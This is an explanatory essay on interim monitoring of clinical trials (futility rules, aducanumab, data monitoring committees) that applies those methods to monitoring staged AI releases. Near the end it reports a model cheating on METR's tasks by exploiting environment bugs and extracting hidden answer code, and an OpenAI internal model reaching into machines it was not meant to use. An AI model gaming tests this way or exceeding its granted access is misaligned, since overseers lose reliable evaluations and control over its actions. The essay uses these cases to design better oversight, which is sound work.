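Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the design assumption for the main calculation of conditional power, because early trends vary so much. In a trial planned with 90% power that stops if conditional power falls below 20%, checking six times under the current trend raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to 31%. Under the design assumption, that chance cannot exceed 12.5%, however often the committee looks. However, using the current trend identifies a useless drug sooner, according to *A retrospective analysis of conditional power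 assumptions in clinical trials*.

LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, shows how the current trend can mislead. At about half its planned events, conditional power under the current trend was 10%, below the trial's 20% threshold, and the committee recommended halting enrollment. The sponsor's final analysis found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power would have been 62% under the design assumption. The reversal may also have had other causes, since the interim analysis used the treating doctors' assessments of cancer progression and the final analysis used a central review.

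Reverse conditional power doesn't require an assumption about the true treatment effect. It is the probability that a trial whose final z-score just reaches 1.96 would have looked this bad or worse at the interim analysis. For z = 0.5 halfway through the trial, that probability is about 10%. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5% or below, so this trial would continue.

### Binding and non-binding rules

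Futility rules slightly reduce false positives, because some of the useless drugs they stop would otherwise have passed the final test. If the rule is binding, the trial's designers can lower the final cutoff to offset this reduction. In a one-sided 2.5% test with a harsh rule that stops any trial whose z is below 1 at halfway, only about 2.0% of useless drugs would pass the usual cutoff of 1.96 at the end. The designers could then lower the cutoff to about 1.85 and bring the false positive rate back to 2.5%. The lower cutoff is valid only if the committee always obeys the rule. If it ignored the rule and let every trial continue, 3.2% of useless drugs would pass.

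A non-binding rule leaves the final cutoff at 1.96, so the committee can continue the trial past the threshold without raising the false-positive rate. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against lowering the cutoff, because committees almost always weigh other factors. An AI developer that can override its own release limits also has a non-binding rule, but overriding those limits raises the risk of a false approval.

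### The aducanumab trials

In 2015, Biogen began ENGAGE and EMERGE, two nearly identical trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Together they enrolled 3,285 patients, and each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 78 weeks. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes the futility rule. After about half the participants in each trial had reached week 78, statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power, assuming that its remaining patients would show the average effect seen in both trials combined. A trial could count as futile if its conditional power was below 20%.

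| High dose compared with placebo | ENGAGE | EMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline in data up to December 2018 | 15% more | 18% less |
| Conditional power, using the combined effect | 0% | 12% |
| Conditional power, using each trial's own effect | 0% | 59% |
| Decline in data up to March 2019 | 2% more | 22% less |

Both trials fell below the threshold on the planned calculation. The committee recommended stopping, and Biogen announced the end of the trials in March 2019. Later that year, with the additional data, the company decided the trials could support an application for approval. At a meeting in June 2019, the FDA told Biogen that it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility.

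The rule assumed that the drug had the same effect in both trials. When that is true, pooling makes sense because the combined estimate is more precise. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that an effective drug would wrongly reach the 20% threshold in 4.6% of trials with pooling, compared with 9.2% without it. But if the drug works in only one trial, pooling raises the chance of wrongly stopping that trial to 17%. The rule also assumed that the effect was constant over time, but Biogen had changed the dosing partway through so that more patients could reach the high dose, and this change affected more patients in EMERGE. Gallo and Roychoudhury suggest that when two trials' results differ this much, a committee could continue to a later look rather than choose between stopping immediately and running to the end.

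It doesn't follow that the drug worked. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that in EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points on an 18-point scale of impairment, and those on the high dose by 1.35. If a drug is useless, the chance that at least one of two trials shows a significant benefit is about 4.9%, while the chance that both do is 0.06%. Relying on EMERGE and explaining away ENGAGE is closer to requiring a significant benefit in one trial than in both.

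The FDA was divided. Dunn (2021), in an FDA memo, treated EMERGE as a positive trial. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reported that the agency's statistician Tristan Massie thought EMERGE's data did not hold up to scrutiny, and that the FDA's outside advisers doubted Biogen's explanation of the difference between the trials. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021, though its statisticians dissented, according to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*. The FDA based the approval on a surrogate outcome, the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain, and required Biogen to run another trial. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug and end that trial, so it is still unknown whether EMERGE's result was real.

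### Why early stops exaggerate benefits

Stopping for benefit distorts the result in the opposite direction. In the five-look design with O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, a trial can stop for benefit at its second look only if z reaches 3.36. If the drug's true effect equals the one a 90%-power trial was designed to detect, the average z at that look is 2.05, so every trial that stops there will report an effect at least 1.64 times the true one. For trials that stop at the third look, the minimum is 1.07 times.

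Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured how much trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate the treatment effect. They matched 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that did not stop early. Averaged across questions, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). So if the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would typically show 43%. The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. Having a formal stopping rule made no difference once the number of events was accounted for.

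Several groups of statisticians objected in letters to the journal, published together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that the comparison found a difference because it had sorted trials by their results. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a drug's true benefit is 1 and that each half of a trial is equally likely to show 0 or 2. Out of 1,000 trials, 500 show 2 in the first half and stop. The other 500 finish, half of them with an average of 1 and half with 0, so the completed trials report 0.5 on average. The stopped trials report 2, four times as much, although all of the trials tested the same drug. Pooling all the data, with equal weight for each half-trial, gives an average of exactly 1.

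Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes likewise argued that, when evidence is pooled, averaging stopped and completed trials offsets the exaggerated results, and leaving out the stopped trials would introduce bias. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the real literature differs from the simulations. Journals may favour striking results, and an apparent success may discourage anyone from running the later trials that would correct it. In the example, a reviewer would then have mostly 2s to average. Even when Bassler and colleagues included the stopped trials in the comparison group, the ratio was 0.85.

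I don't think the 0.71 measures the bias in a typical early stop, because some gap would appear even in a perfect literature.

A reader of a single early-stopped trial most needs to know how much to discount its result, and the ratio does not measure that. Statistical methods for that adjustment exist, as Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming pointed out in their letter, but researchers seldom apply them. Of the 143 trials in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, 129 did not report an adjusted analysis.

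### Should the stopping rule matter at all?

Some statisticians deny that repeated looks at the data require a correction. Suppose that 12 patients each try two drugs, and 9 prefer the new one. If the researchers planned to enrol 12 patients, equally good drugs would produce a result at least this favourable 7.3% of the time. If they planned to continue until a third patient preferred the old drug, the figure is 3.3%. The same 12 answers therefore pass a one-sided 5% test only under the second plan.

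According to the likelihood principle, the plan should make no difference. If p is the true share of patients who prefer the new drug, the probability of these answers is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under either plan, so the data support any given value of p equally well under both. Bayesian statisticians reach the same conclusion. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the drug's effect before the trial, and update it with the data. The researchers' reasons for stopping don't enter the calculation, as long as those reasons depended only on data already included in it.

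Frequentists answer that the 5% limit applies to the whole procedure, including the stopping rule. A Bayesian whose prior treats all effects as equally likely, and who stops once the probability of benefit reaches 97.5%, is in effect stopping at a z of 1.96. With five looks, about 7% of useless drugs would pass instead of 2.5%.

Bayesians can reply that such a prior is unreasonable, because very large benefits are rare. A sceptical prior could instead be centred on no effect, with a 2.5% chance that the drug is at least as good as the designers hoped. With that prior, the same 97.5% threshold requires a z of 3.30 at the first of five looks, and 2.71, 2.49, 2.37 and 2.29 at the later ones. These cutoffs fall over time, much as O'Brien and Fleming's do, without any correction for the number of looks. The prior also shrinks exaggerated estimates. If a trial stops at the second look with a z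 of 3.36, the estimated benefit is 1.64 times what the designers hoped for, and the prior reduces that to 0.86 times.

The two approaches can therefore lead to similar caution in practice. The Coronary Drug Project used a method that the statistician Jerome Cornfield based on the likelihood principle, and DeMets and colleagues report that it too required much more than 1.96 early in the trial. Trials also use Bayesian rules to stop for futility. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues report that three trials of the blood thinner heparin in critically ill COVID-19 patients, analyzed together, stopped once there was at least a 95% probability that the benefit was too small to matter.

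The remaining disagreement is about who chooses the prior. The sceptical cutoffs stay the same when a committee adds looks, so each added look still raises the share of useless drugs that pass. A Bayesian accepts this because the probability for the drug being tested is correct if the prior is. A regulator reviewing drugs from companies that profit from approval has less reason to trust the prior, and a limit on false positives holds whether or not the company was too optimistic.

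## Setting up a data monitoring committee and keeping its results confidential

A limit on false positives holds only if nobody adjusts the trial in response to its interim results. The people who designed the trial and are paying for it have the most reason to adjust it, so the monitoring committee keeps the interim results from them.

### Where the committees came from

In early randomised trials, the investigators, the funder or a steering committee reviewed the data, as Ellenberg explains in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012). There were no agreed criteria for stopping a trial, and many people often knew the results.

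The Greenberg Report, which a group of outside advisers wrote for the US National Heart Institute in 1967, was the first to recommend a formal committee to review a trial's safety, effectiveness and conduct as the data came in. The advisers reasoned that somebody had to look at the data to protect patients, and that people closely involved in a trial might not be objective about it. Some trials already had committees by then, according to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

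At first, most trials with committees were government-funded. Drug companies took up the practice in the 1990s, as more of their trials measured deaths and serious illness. The 2006 document is the FDA's current guidance. The agency issued a draft replacement in February 2024, but in July 2026 its website still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect. Neither document is binding.

### Deciding whether a trial needs one

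US regulations require a committee only for emergency research that goes ahead without every patient's informed consent. Otherwise the sponsor decides. In 2006 the FDA recommended a committee for controlled trials of any size that compare rates of death or serious illness. Other reasons to have one include fragile patients, such as children or the very old, and earlier signs that the treatment is toxic. Trials of symptom relief usually don't need a committee, because even a clear benefit would seldom justify stopping before the sponsor has full safety data.

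A committee can't help a trial that ends before its members have anything to review. If a short trial carries serious risks, the FDA suggests building in pauses so that the committee can review one group of patients' results before the next group enrols. An AI developer whose tests take days could build in similar pauses.

In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA strongly recommends a committee whenever patients are at risk of death or serious harm. It also notes that committees have spread to smaller trials, rare-disease trials and some early-stage trials, and that a few now oversee a drug's whole development programme.

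The committee works alongside several other groups, whose jobs the draft keeps apart.

| Group | Job | Sees outcomes by arm during the trial? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Pays for the trial and makes the final decisions | Normally not |
| Steering committee | Helps run the trial, usually with investigators and company staff as members | No |
| Institutional review board | Protects patients at the sites it oversees | Generally not |
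| Adjudication committee | Decides whether each reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition | No |
| Independent statisticians | Prepare the interim reports | Yes |
| Data monitoring committee | Weighs benefit against harm and advises the sponsor | Yes |

Members of the monitoring committee shouldn't also adjudicate trial events, because a member who knows that the drug arm has had fewer heart attacks might judge the next borderline case differently.

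### Choosing the members

The sponsor or the steering committee appoints the data monitoring committee, which can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician who understands the effects of repeated looks at the data. The FDA suggests adding an ethicist when the risks are unusually high. It also sees value in including someone who has the disease or a close relative of someone who does. That person should not be a patient in the trial, because knowing the interim results could affect whether they keep taking the medicine. Long trials need a few extra members, since some will leave.

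The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. In 2006 the FDA advised that members should generally have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor, apart from their pay for serving. The FDA's draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors, whose products might sell better if the trial failed.

Other conflicts of interest don't involve money. An investigator who enrols patients in the trial can't serve, because investigators are not supposed to see interim results. People with strong opinions about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The sponsor should also find out whether a candidate sits on the committee of a competing trial, and should tell the other members about any connection it considers too minor to disqualify the candidate.

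The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), a partnership founded by Duke University and the FDA, recommends that after their appointment, members report new connections at every meeting and resign if one undermines their independence. It also accepts that senior experts will often have some past link to the sponsor.

The FDA acknowledged in its 2006 guidance that data monitoring committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent, because the sponsor generally selects the members, gives them their task and pays them. The corresponding section of the 2024 draft guidance omits this point, although the sponsor's role has hardly changed.

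### Writing the charter

Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter, but both must agree to it. The FDA wants every committee member's agreement on record before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols, because no one can be sure that a procedure added later isn't a reaction to the results.

The FDA's list of minimum contents covers the schedule of meetings and analyses, who may attend, who prepares the reports and who may read them. Three less obvious items protect the committee's judgement:

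- The charter explains how members can leave or be replaced and how the committee can be disbanded, including how the FDA will learn the reasons. Without such rules, a sponsor could quietly replace members whose advice it disliked.
- It defines a quorum by discipline as well as by number, so that the doctors can't settle a statistical question while the statistician is away.
- It bars the committee from redesigning the trial after seeing unblinded results. Members may still recommend changes for safety, such as a lower dose or a warning in the consent form.

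The FDA has noticed that charters are getting longer. CTTI prefers short ones, free of jargon and legal language, that give the committee room to use its judgement. It also wants the charter to explain what happens if the sponsor and the committee disagree.

The committee should hold its first meeting before the trial begins. Members review the protocol and the stopping boundary, and can ask for changes while there are no results to influence anyone.

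### Who prepares the figures

Somebody has to combine the outcomes with the treatment codes to produce the monitoring committee's report. The trial's own statistician knows the study best, and the FDA acknowledged in 2006 that having that person do it had mostly worked well. It causes trouble when the trial's leaders consider changing the trial. The statistician would be the only person in the discussion who knew which option would make the drug look better, and could reveal it by an opinion or even a facial expression.

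The FDA therefore sees advantages in using outside statisticians who have no part in running the trial. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the sponsor usually pays them too.

CTTI recommends that the statisticians receive data on a regular schedule, not only before meetings, so that they can answer urgent questions. The committee should also be able to request extra analyses or call extra meetings without notifying the sponsor. If the sponsor heard that the committee had asked for every liver test, it would know what the members were worried about.

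Printed reports often call the arms A and B, and members receive the key separately in case someone loses a report. The FDA thinks members should have the key. Side effects can reveal which arm received the drug, so a report that fully concealed the arms would have to use different codes for side effects and benefits, and the committee could not then weigh one against the other. Members also need to know whether a trend points to harm or benefit, which the board of the arrhythmia trial couldn't tell when the arms were labeled Drug X and Drug Y.

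Labeling the trial arms A and B does not make a report safe to share. The FDA's draft guidance treats any results split this way as unblinded, even if the reader doesn't know which arm is which.

### Open and closed sessions

A typical meeting begins with an open session, where the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff can join the committee members. They discuss recruitment, dropouts, missing data and other matters that don't require comparing the trial arms. The sponsor can also tell the committee about results from other trials.

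The sponsor and investigators leave after the open session. In the closed session, the members and the statistician who prepared the report review the results by arm. Some sponsors insist on sending a representative to it, in which case the FDA advises the committee to keep the option of an executive session for members only. The minutes also have open and closed parts, and the closed part normally stays within the committee until the trial ends.

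Outcome figures that combine the arms can also suggest whether the drug works. Suppose earlier research suggests that 10% of untreated patients will die, and the open report shows that 8% of all patients have died. If the arms are equal in size, a sponsor could estimate that the death rate on the drug is about 6%. That estimate may be badly wrong, since the trial might have enrolled healthier patients, but people can still act on it. The FDA therefore suggests giving combined outcome data only to staff who need them for their work.

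CTTI also advises members not to discuss the trial outside meetings, and to meet somewhere neutral rather than at the sponsor's offices or at "particularly luxurious locations".

### What the committee tells the sponsor

The committee can recommend continuing the trial as planned, continuing with changes, suspending enrolment until it resolves a question, or stopping. It most often recommends continuing as planned, for which the FDA's model wording is "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed."

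Even a recommendation to continue carries some information. Suppose the five-look design with an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary also has a rule to stop for futility if conditional power, under the designers' assumption, falls below 20%. If the committee recommends continuing at the third look, an outsider can guess that z is between 0.17 and 2.68. The chance of z being in this range is 43% if the drug is useless and 56% if it is as good as the designers hoped, so the recommendation is almost no help in telling which is true.

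A committee that recommends changing the trial has to give the sponsor a reason to act. The FDA advises the committee to share only the minimum data necessary for the decision, and suggests that the sponsor limit who sees the data until it has decided. CTTI recommends sending the recommendation to a steering committee or to senior people at the sponsor with the authority to act on it, not to the staff who run the trial day to day.

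If the sponsor disagrees with the committee, CTTI recommends that the two sides first try to agree. If they can't, the sponsor has the final say, but it should send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulators and the review boards, which can then act independently. Under FDA rules, a sponsor must also investigate a recommendation that arises from an excess of serious side effects, and report it if the drug may be responsible.

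Neither the FDA's two documents nor CTTI's recommendations include figures on how often sponsors follow a committee's advice. In FLOW, the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial and the aducanumab trials, the sponsor followed the committee's advice to stop. Those cases can't establish a rate, because trials that stop early attract attention, while a sponsor that ignored advice to stop might never have to explain why publicly.

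### Why the sponsor should not know

A sponsor that knows the interim results can no longer change the trial without raising suspicion. Suppose a trial of a heart drug that has no effect could use either of two statistically independent outcomes as its primary outcome, and the sponsor sees the results for both halfway through. If the sponsor picks the better-looking one, the drug will pass a one-sided 2.5% test about 4.5% of the time. If it chooses without seeing the results, the rate is still 2.5%.

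Sponsors quite often have a good reason to change an outcome or the entry criteria during a trial, because trials last for years and another company's results or a new diagnostic test can appear in that time. A blinded sponsor can make the change and keep the trial's error rate. If the sponsor is unblinded, the same change could introduce a bias that nobody can measure, even if the sponsor acted honestly. The same problem affects the analysis plan, where a decision about how to handle missing patients or which subgroup to examine could move a borderline result across the cutoff.

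Another reason to keep a company blinded is that interim results can be very valuable to its shareholders. The FDA notes that blinding may protect the company from securities problems. Executives may also want the results for ordinary business decisions, such as whether to build a factory or start another trial.

The FDA discourages access for such purposes, but it suggests precautions for sponsors with a compelling need. They should speak to the agency first, put their questions in writing, and ask for a yes or no rather than a number. Only a few named employees should receive the answer, and those employees should have no further part in managing the trial.

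### The LIGHT trial

Orexigen Therapeutics needed interim results because the FDA wanted evidence that its weight-loss pill, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, did not greatly increase the risk of heart disease. The LIGHT trial randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people at raised cardiovascular risk to the pill or a placebo, and counted cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes. It was a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a drug is not worse than placebo by more than a stated margin. The first analysis, at 25% of the planned events, had to rule out a doubling of the risk, and the full trial had to rule out a 40% increase.

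The drug passed the first test, and the FDA approved it in September 2014 while the trial continued. In March 2015 Orexigen made the 25% results public in connection with a patent. They appeared to show that the drug prevented heart disease.

The investigators, led by cardiologist Steven Nissen, published the later results in *JAMA* in 2016. A hazard ratio below 1 means fewer events on the drug, and the arms were almost equal in size.

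| Share of planned events | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 25% | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |

Between the two analyses, 55 events occurred on the drug and 43 on placebo. By the second analysis, the apparent 41% reduction had shrunk to 12%, and the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.34, so the data were compatible with either benefit or harm.

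The first result had a z-score of about 2.5. An O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would have required 4.33 to claim a benefit at that point. A Pocock-type function would have required only 2.37, so a trial using it could have stopped and claimed a benefit that the next set of events did not support.

After the disclosure, the trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and the sponsor agreed. The trial never reached the number of events it needed to test the 40% margin, and Nissen and his colleagues concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain. The company had needed only a yes or no answer on whether the first analysis ruled out a doubling of the risk. Publishing the hazard ratio kept patients and doctors from learning whether the drug met the stricter 40% margin.

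### AstraZeneca's vaccine trial

In LIGHT, the sponsor released results while the trial was still collecting events. In AstraZeneca's American COVID-19 vaccine trial, the company was entitled to announce its results but chose to use older data.

The trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine had 32,449 participants, with two people on the vaccine for every one on placebo. On 22 March 2021, the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, based on 141 cases up to 17 February. The monitoring committee had seen newer data and objected in a letter to the company and US government agencies. Within a day, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had convened the committee, issued a public statement describing the committee's concern that the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy.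 *The Washington Post* reported that the committee's letter put the efficacy in the newer data between 69% and 74%.

On 25 March, AstraZeneca announced an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. If these included all of the original cases, the two percentages imply an efficacy of only about two-thirds based on the 49 added cases alone, though 49 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The three-point difference didn't change the case for the vaccine. The committee objected to the choice of data, because a company that can pick its cutoff date can pick a favourable one. Its letter led to a public correction because a government institute was involved in the trial and was willing to speak. A committee that reports only to a company would not have had this way to make its objection public. CTTI expects direct contact between committees and regulators to be rare, and wants the charter to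 set out how it would work.

### How committees work in practice

Most members learn by doing the job. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK. Eighteen had trained in medicine, statistics or both. Four had served as their committee's ethicist, but just one of the 22 had an academic qualification in ethics. Only one had received training specifically for committee work. Many thought recruitment was somewhat exclusive, and some worried that trials were using committees unnecessarily. The members disagreed about whether ethicists helped. The researchers chose whom to interview, so these numbers can't show how common each view is among members generally.

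CTTI agrees that learning on the job isn't enough, because the work is complex and there are few candidates. It encourages every committee to include a newcomer and wants professional societies to keep lists of experienced members. With such a small pool, the same people sit on many committees, including those for competing products, and a sponsor may struggle to find an expert with no ties to it.

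*A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how four drug companies faced this problem when they set up a joint committee for studies of drug safety in everyday medical use. All four had worked for years with many of the leading endocrinologists. They paid the members through a contractor so that no single company controlled the process. In hindsight, the companies thought they could also have let the contractor or a professional society look for candidates.

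The strongest objection to sponsors paying committee members is that members who want further appointments have a reason not to upset sponsors. Paying through a contractor makes members somewhat more independent of the sponsor, but the contractor also wants the sponsor's business. A government funder has no commercial interest, though it may still want a trial it has paid for to succeed. The FDA's advice addresses members' outside financial ties and leaves the sponsor in charge of appointments.

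Secrecy makes these concerns harder to check. The case for it is strong during a trial, as LIGHT shows, but much weaker once the results are public. The FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial, and CTTI recommends making minutes and reports available to the sponsor and regulators as needed, but neither recommends publishing them. CTTI does encourage committee members to write up instructive cases, within the charter's confidentiality rules.

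*A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, which covers trials in children, found that published trial reports commonly named the committee members but not their employers, and did not establish whether the members were independent. A reader who wants to know whether a member had worked for the sponsor would have to look up each member.

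## Monitoring the staged release of an AI system that stays unchanged

Trial methods fit best when the AI system is a frozen model, meaning its weights and safeguards do not change while evidence about it comes in. Suppose a developer releases such a model to a small group of users, then a larger group, then everyone. A committee counts serious incidents as sessions accumulate (a session is one conversation or task from start to finish) and can recommend a pause at any point. Every session tests the same system, so the committee can add up the results, much as FLOW's committee added up kidney failures.

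Before the first session, the designers have to decide what counts as an incident, what incident rate they expect from an acceptable model, what rate is intolerable, how many sessions each stage allows, and which type of error to limit to 5%.

### Defining an incident

METR (2026) had a problem with definitions when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

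| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a developer had promised to hold back any model with a horizon above 40 hours, the same test runs would have supported either releasing the model or holding it back, depending on how they were scored. METR had a standard scoring method before it saw the results, but a developer that chose its method afterwards could pick whichever one led to the decision it wanted.

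Incidents in real use also need a definition. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of giving its staff limited access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company then saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured. It paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI classed everything the new safeguards missed as low-severity. In one of these cases, the model, without good reason, connected to other running machines under its owner's account and tried unsuccessfully to reach machines belonging to other employees.

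Reviewers may disagree about whether an event is a serious incident. The definition therefore has to be written before the release, with examples of borderline cases, and the people who apply it should not know how close the incident count is to a limit. Clinical trials use adjudication committees for the same reason.

Late reports are also a problem, as they were in the arrhythmia trial. In a release, the developer knows about each session immediately but may hear about any damage it caused weeks later, so early counts make the model look safer than it is. One remedy is to count a session only after it is, say, two weeks old.

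Nine of the twelve developer safety policies that METR compared set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm. In its policy, Microsoft defends thresholds stated in words because they are flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. That flexibility is useful because a count covers only the harms that somebody thought to define, but nobody can calculate an error rate for a threshold stated in words. A committee could apply a numerical limit to the harms it has defined and use its judgement for the rest, as trial committees do.

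### The two rates and the size of each stage

Suppose the developer's previous model caused 2 serious incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the designers decide that 6 would be intolerable. The rate of 2 is an estimate, and if it came from 10 incidents in 50,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.7 per 10,000. The designers don't have to estimate the limit of 6, because it is their decision about how much harm is acceptable, like the non-inferiority margin in the LIGHT trial.

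A stricter margin requires far more sessions. With the test described below, the committee needs about 12,000 sessions on average to clear a model that matches the baseline of 2 against an intolerable rate of 6. It needs about 35,000 if the intolerable rate is 4 and about 110,000 if it is 3.

Each stage should be large enough for the committee to learn something and small enough to limit the damage from a bad model. At the intolerable rate, a stage of 10,000 sessions would produce 6 serious incidents on average, and one of 100,000 would produce 60. In the example below, the committee reviews the data after 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sessions in total.

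### Which mistake the 5% should limit

The null hypothesis should be that the model is not acceptable, so that the 5% significance level limits the chance of approving an unacceptable model. If the committee instead presumed the model acceptable, a developer could pass by keeping the test short. For example, a model with the intolerable rate of serious incidents has a 55% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without one.

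This choice also makes the limit on false approvals less dependent on the uncertain baseline. The chance of a false approval is calculated at 6 incidents per 10,000, the rate the designers chose. If the baseline estimate of 2 per 10,000 is wrong, the committee may pause good models too often, but the limit still holds.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI audits. An auditor who finds a serious failure has shown that the system is not robust, but a system that passes a targeted set of tests may still have failures the auditor didn't find.

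The drawback is that good models wait longer, and some never get through. Regulators accept this drawback for drugs because patients can't judge the evidence for themselves. The case for accepting it is weaker for an AI model whose worst incidents are minor, and its designers could reasonably choose 10% or 20% instead of 5%.

### Pausing at 20 and clearing at one tenth

The committee compares how well the two rates explain the incidents so far. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed count if the true rate is 6, divided by its probability if the true rate is 2. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which gives

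Likelihood ratio = 3ᵏ × e^(−4m)

Here k is the number of incidents and m is the number of sessions in tens of thousands. Each incident triples the ratio, because incidents are three times as common at the intolerable rate. Every 10,000 sessions multiply it by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, because the intolerable rate would produce four more incidents on average over that many sessions.

The committee recommends a pause if the ratio reaches 20 and clears the model if the ratio falls to 1/10. After 10,000 sessions with 7 incidents, the ratio is 2,187 × 0.0183, or about 40, so the committee recommends a pause. With 6 incidents, the ratio is about 13, and the release continues at its current size. With 1 incident, it is about 1/18, and the committee clears the model.

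| Sessions so far | Incidents expected at rates 2 and 6 | Pause at | Clear at | Model with rate 2: cleared by now | Model with rate 6: paused by now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2 and 6 | 7 or more | 1 or fewer | 41% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 6 and 18 | 14 or more | 8 or fewer | 86% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 20 and 60 | 40 or more | 34 or fewer | 99% | 98% |

The committee doesn't have to wait for these three looks. Three incidents in the first 750 sessions are enough for a pause, and about 5,800 sessions without an incident are enough to clear the model.

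### Why the limits hold for any number of looks

Suppose the true rate is 2 per 10,000, and treat the likelihood ratio as a gambler's stake that starts at $1. Each session is a bet. With probability 0.0002 there is an incident and the stake triples. Otherwise it shrinks slightly, by a factor of 0.9994/0.9998. The average result of a $1 bet is

0.0002 × 3 + 0.9998 × (0.9994/0.9998) = 0.0006 + 0.9994 = 1

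So each bet is fair, and no rule for when to quit can raise the gambler's average above $1. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as the stake reaches $20, which happens in a share p of all games. Those games contribute at least 20p to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because the stake never becomes negative. Since the average is at most 1, p is at most 1/20.

This result is Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville. It holds for the whole game, so the committee can check the results after every session, or only on days when somebody is worried, and the chance of ever wrongly pausing a model with a rate of 2 stays at or below 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid and a stake with this property an e-process.

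The clearing limit works the same way, but uses the inverse of the ratio. If the true rate is 6, this inverse behaves like a bettor's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 10, which would produce a false approval, is at most 10%.

These limits cap wrongful pauses at 5% and false approvals at 10%. A committee that starts from "not acceptable" should put the stricter cap on false approvals instead, by clearing the model at 1/20 and pausing at 10. At the three looks it would then clear the model at 0, 8 and 33 incidents or fewer and pause at 6, 14 and 39 or more. This change mostly affects the first look, where the committee clears an acceptable model 14% of the time instead of 41%. By the second look, it has cleared an acceptable model 85% of the time with the change and 86% without it.

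The original limits let the committee look at any time, which makes them stricter than necessary when it looks only a few times. With only the three looks in the table, the committee would clear a model with a rate of 6 about 2.3% of the time, far less than the 10% the limits allow. If it looks after every session, this rises to almost 10%. A committee that keeps to a schedule could therefore use less demanding limits, calculated with an alpha spending function. But unlike the likelihood ratio, that function needs a planned total, which was hard to supply in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial.

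The guarantee also covers rates above 6 and below 2, but not the rates in between. A model with a rate of 5, which is nearly intolerable, could be cleared up to about a quarter of the time, so designers should set the intolerable rate at the lowest figure they would refuse to accept.

The guarantee can fail when incidents come in clusters. One attacker who finds a way around the safeguards may use it in many sessions. If incidents always came in threes, a model averaging 6 incidents per 10,000 sessions would average only 2 clusters, and the chance of no incidents in the first 10,000 sessions would be 13.5%, compared with 0.25% if incidents were independent. The designers can reduce the problem by counting each attacker's campaign as one incident, calculating the rate per user, and adjusting both limits to match.

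### Where similar tests are in use

Software companies have used tests like this for years. In a canary test, a company gives a new version of its software to a small random group of users while others keep the old version, and checks for problems before releasing the new version to everyone. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the system at Netflix, where developers had been repeating ordinary tests that are valid only when run once. The replacement test stops when it shows either that the new version is worse or that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. The second result is equivalent to clearing a model.

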